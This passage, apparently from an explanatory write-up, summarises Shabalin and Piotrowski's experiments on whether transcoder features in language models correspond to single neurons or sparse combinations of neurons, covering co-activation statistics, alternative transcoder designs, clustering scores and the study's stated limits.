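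To test whether the model uses the combination, researchers could raise the activations of the four neurons in the original model, without either transcoder. They could first use the feature's proportions and measure the effect on the answer "red", then repeat the test with the same total change in other proportions. A much larger effect for the feature's proportions would suggest that later layers respond to that mixture.

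Shabalin and Piotrowski call the "red" example preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity by recombining neurons. As with the word pairs, they are unsure to what extent the original model represents such features.

### Clusters within a neuron's activations

One polysemantic neuron responds to both "red" and "transparent", and the "red" features also separate its activations into clusters. If Shabalin and Piotrowski's hypothesis about co-active neurons is right, its activations would fall in the "red" cluster when a colour neuron is also active.

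They tested this by recording which neurons were active when a transcoder feature fired. For an ordinary transcoder, the neuron whose weights best matched the feature was among the 128 most active signed neurons 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance for any single neuron. At least one of the next three best matches was among them 77 per cent of the time. If those three were equally likely to be active and independent of each other, each would be active about 39 per cent of the time. So the neurons that best match a feature tend to fire with it, but not reliably enough for a fixed set of four to mark most features.

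They also tried to build the structure into the transcoder. In one design, each signed neuron was the parent of 16 features, which could fire only when that neuron was among the most active. The transcoder's unexplained variance rose only from 19.5 to 22.1 per cent, so a transcoder can reconstruct almost as well when every feature represents part of one neuron's activity.

The training term described earlier, which pulls each feature towards a combination of its four nearest neurons, moved features closer to their single nearest neuron. But it made the next three neurons *less* likely to be active with the feature, reducing the figure of 77 per cent to 57. The term seems to have encouraged copies of neurons instead of combinations.

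Neither design made the clusters easier to identify from other neurons. In the matching test described earlier, K-means scored 76 per cent, the ordinary transcoder 73, the design with sparse combinations 66 and the design with parent neurons 60. The difference between K-means and the ordinary transcoder is within the margin of error. All four scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so small groups of neurons contain some information about which meaning is active.

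Shabalin and Piotrowski list several limits that apply equally to their case for neurons and their case for combinations. They studied mainly English text and strong activations, used language models instead of people as judges, and tested agreement with the layer only through its derivatives. Their main results cover dense models with transcoders that imitate one layer at a time. They also didn't count the features that nearly match a neuron, some of which seem to be sparse combinations, so the number of such combinations in these models is still unknown.
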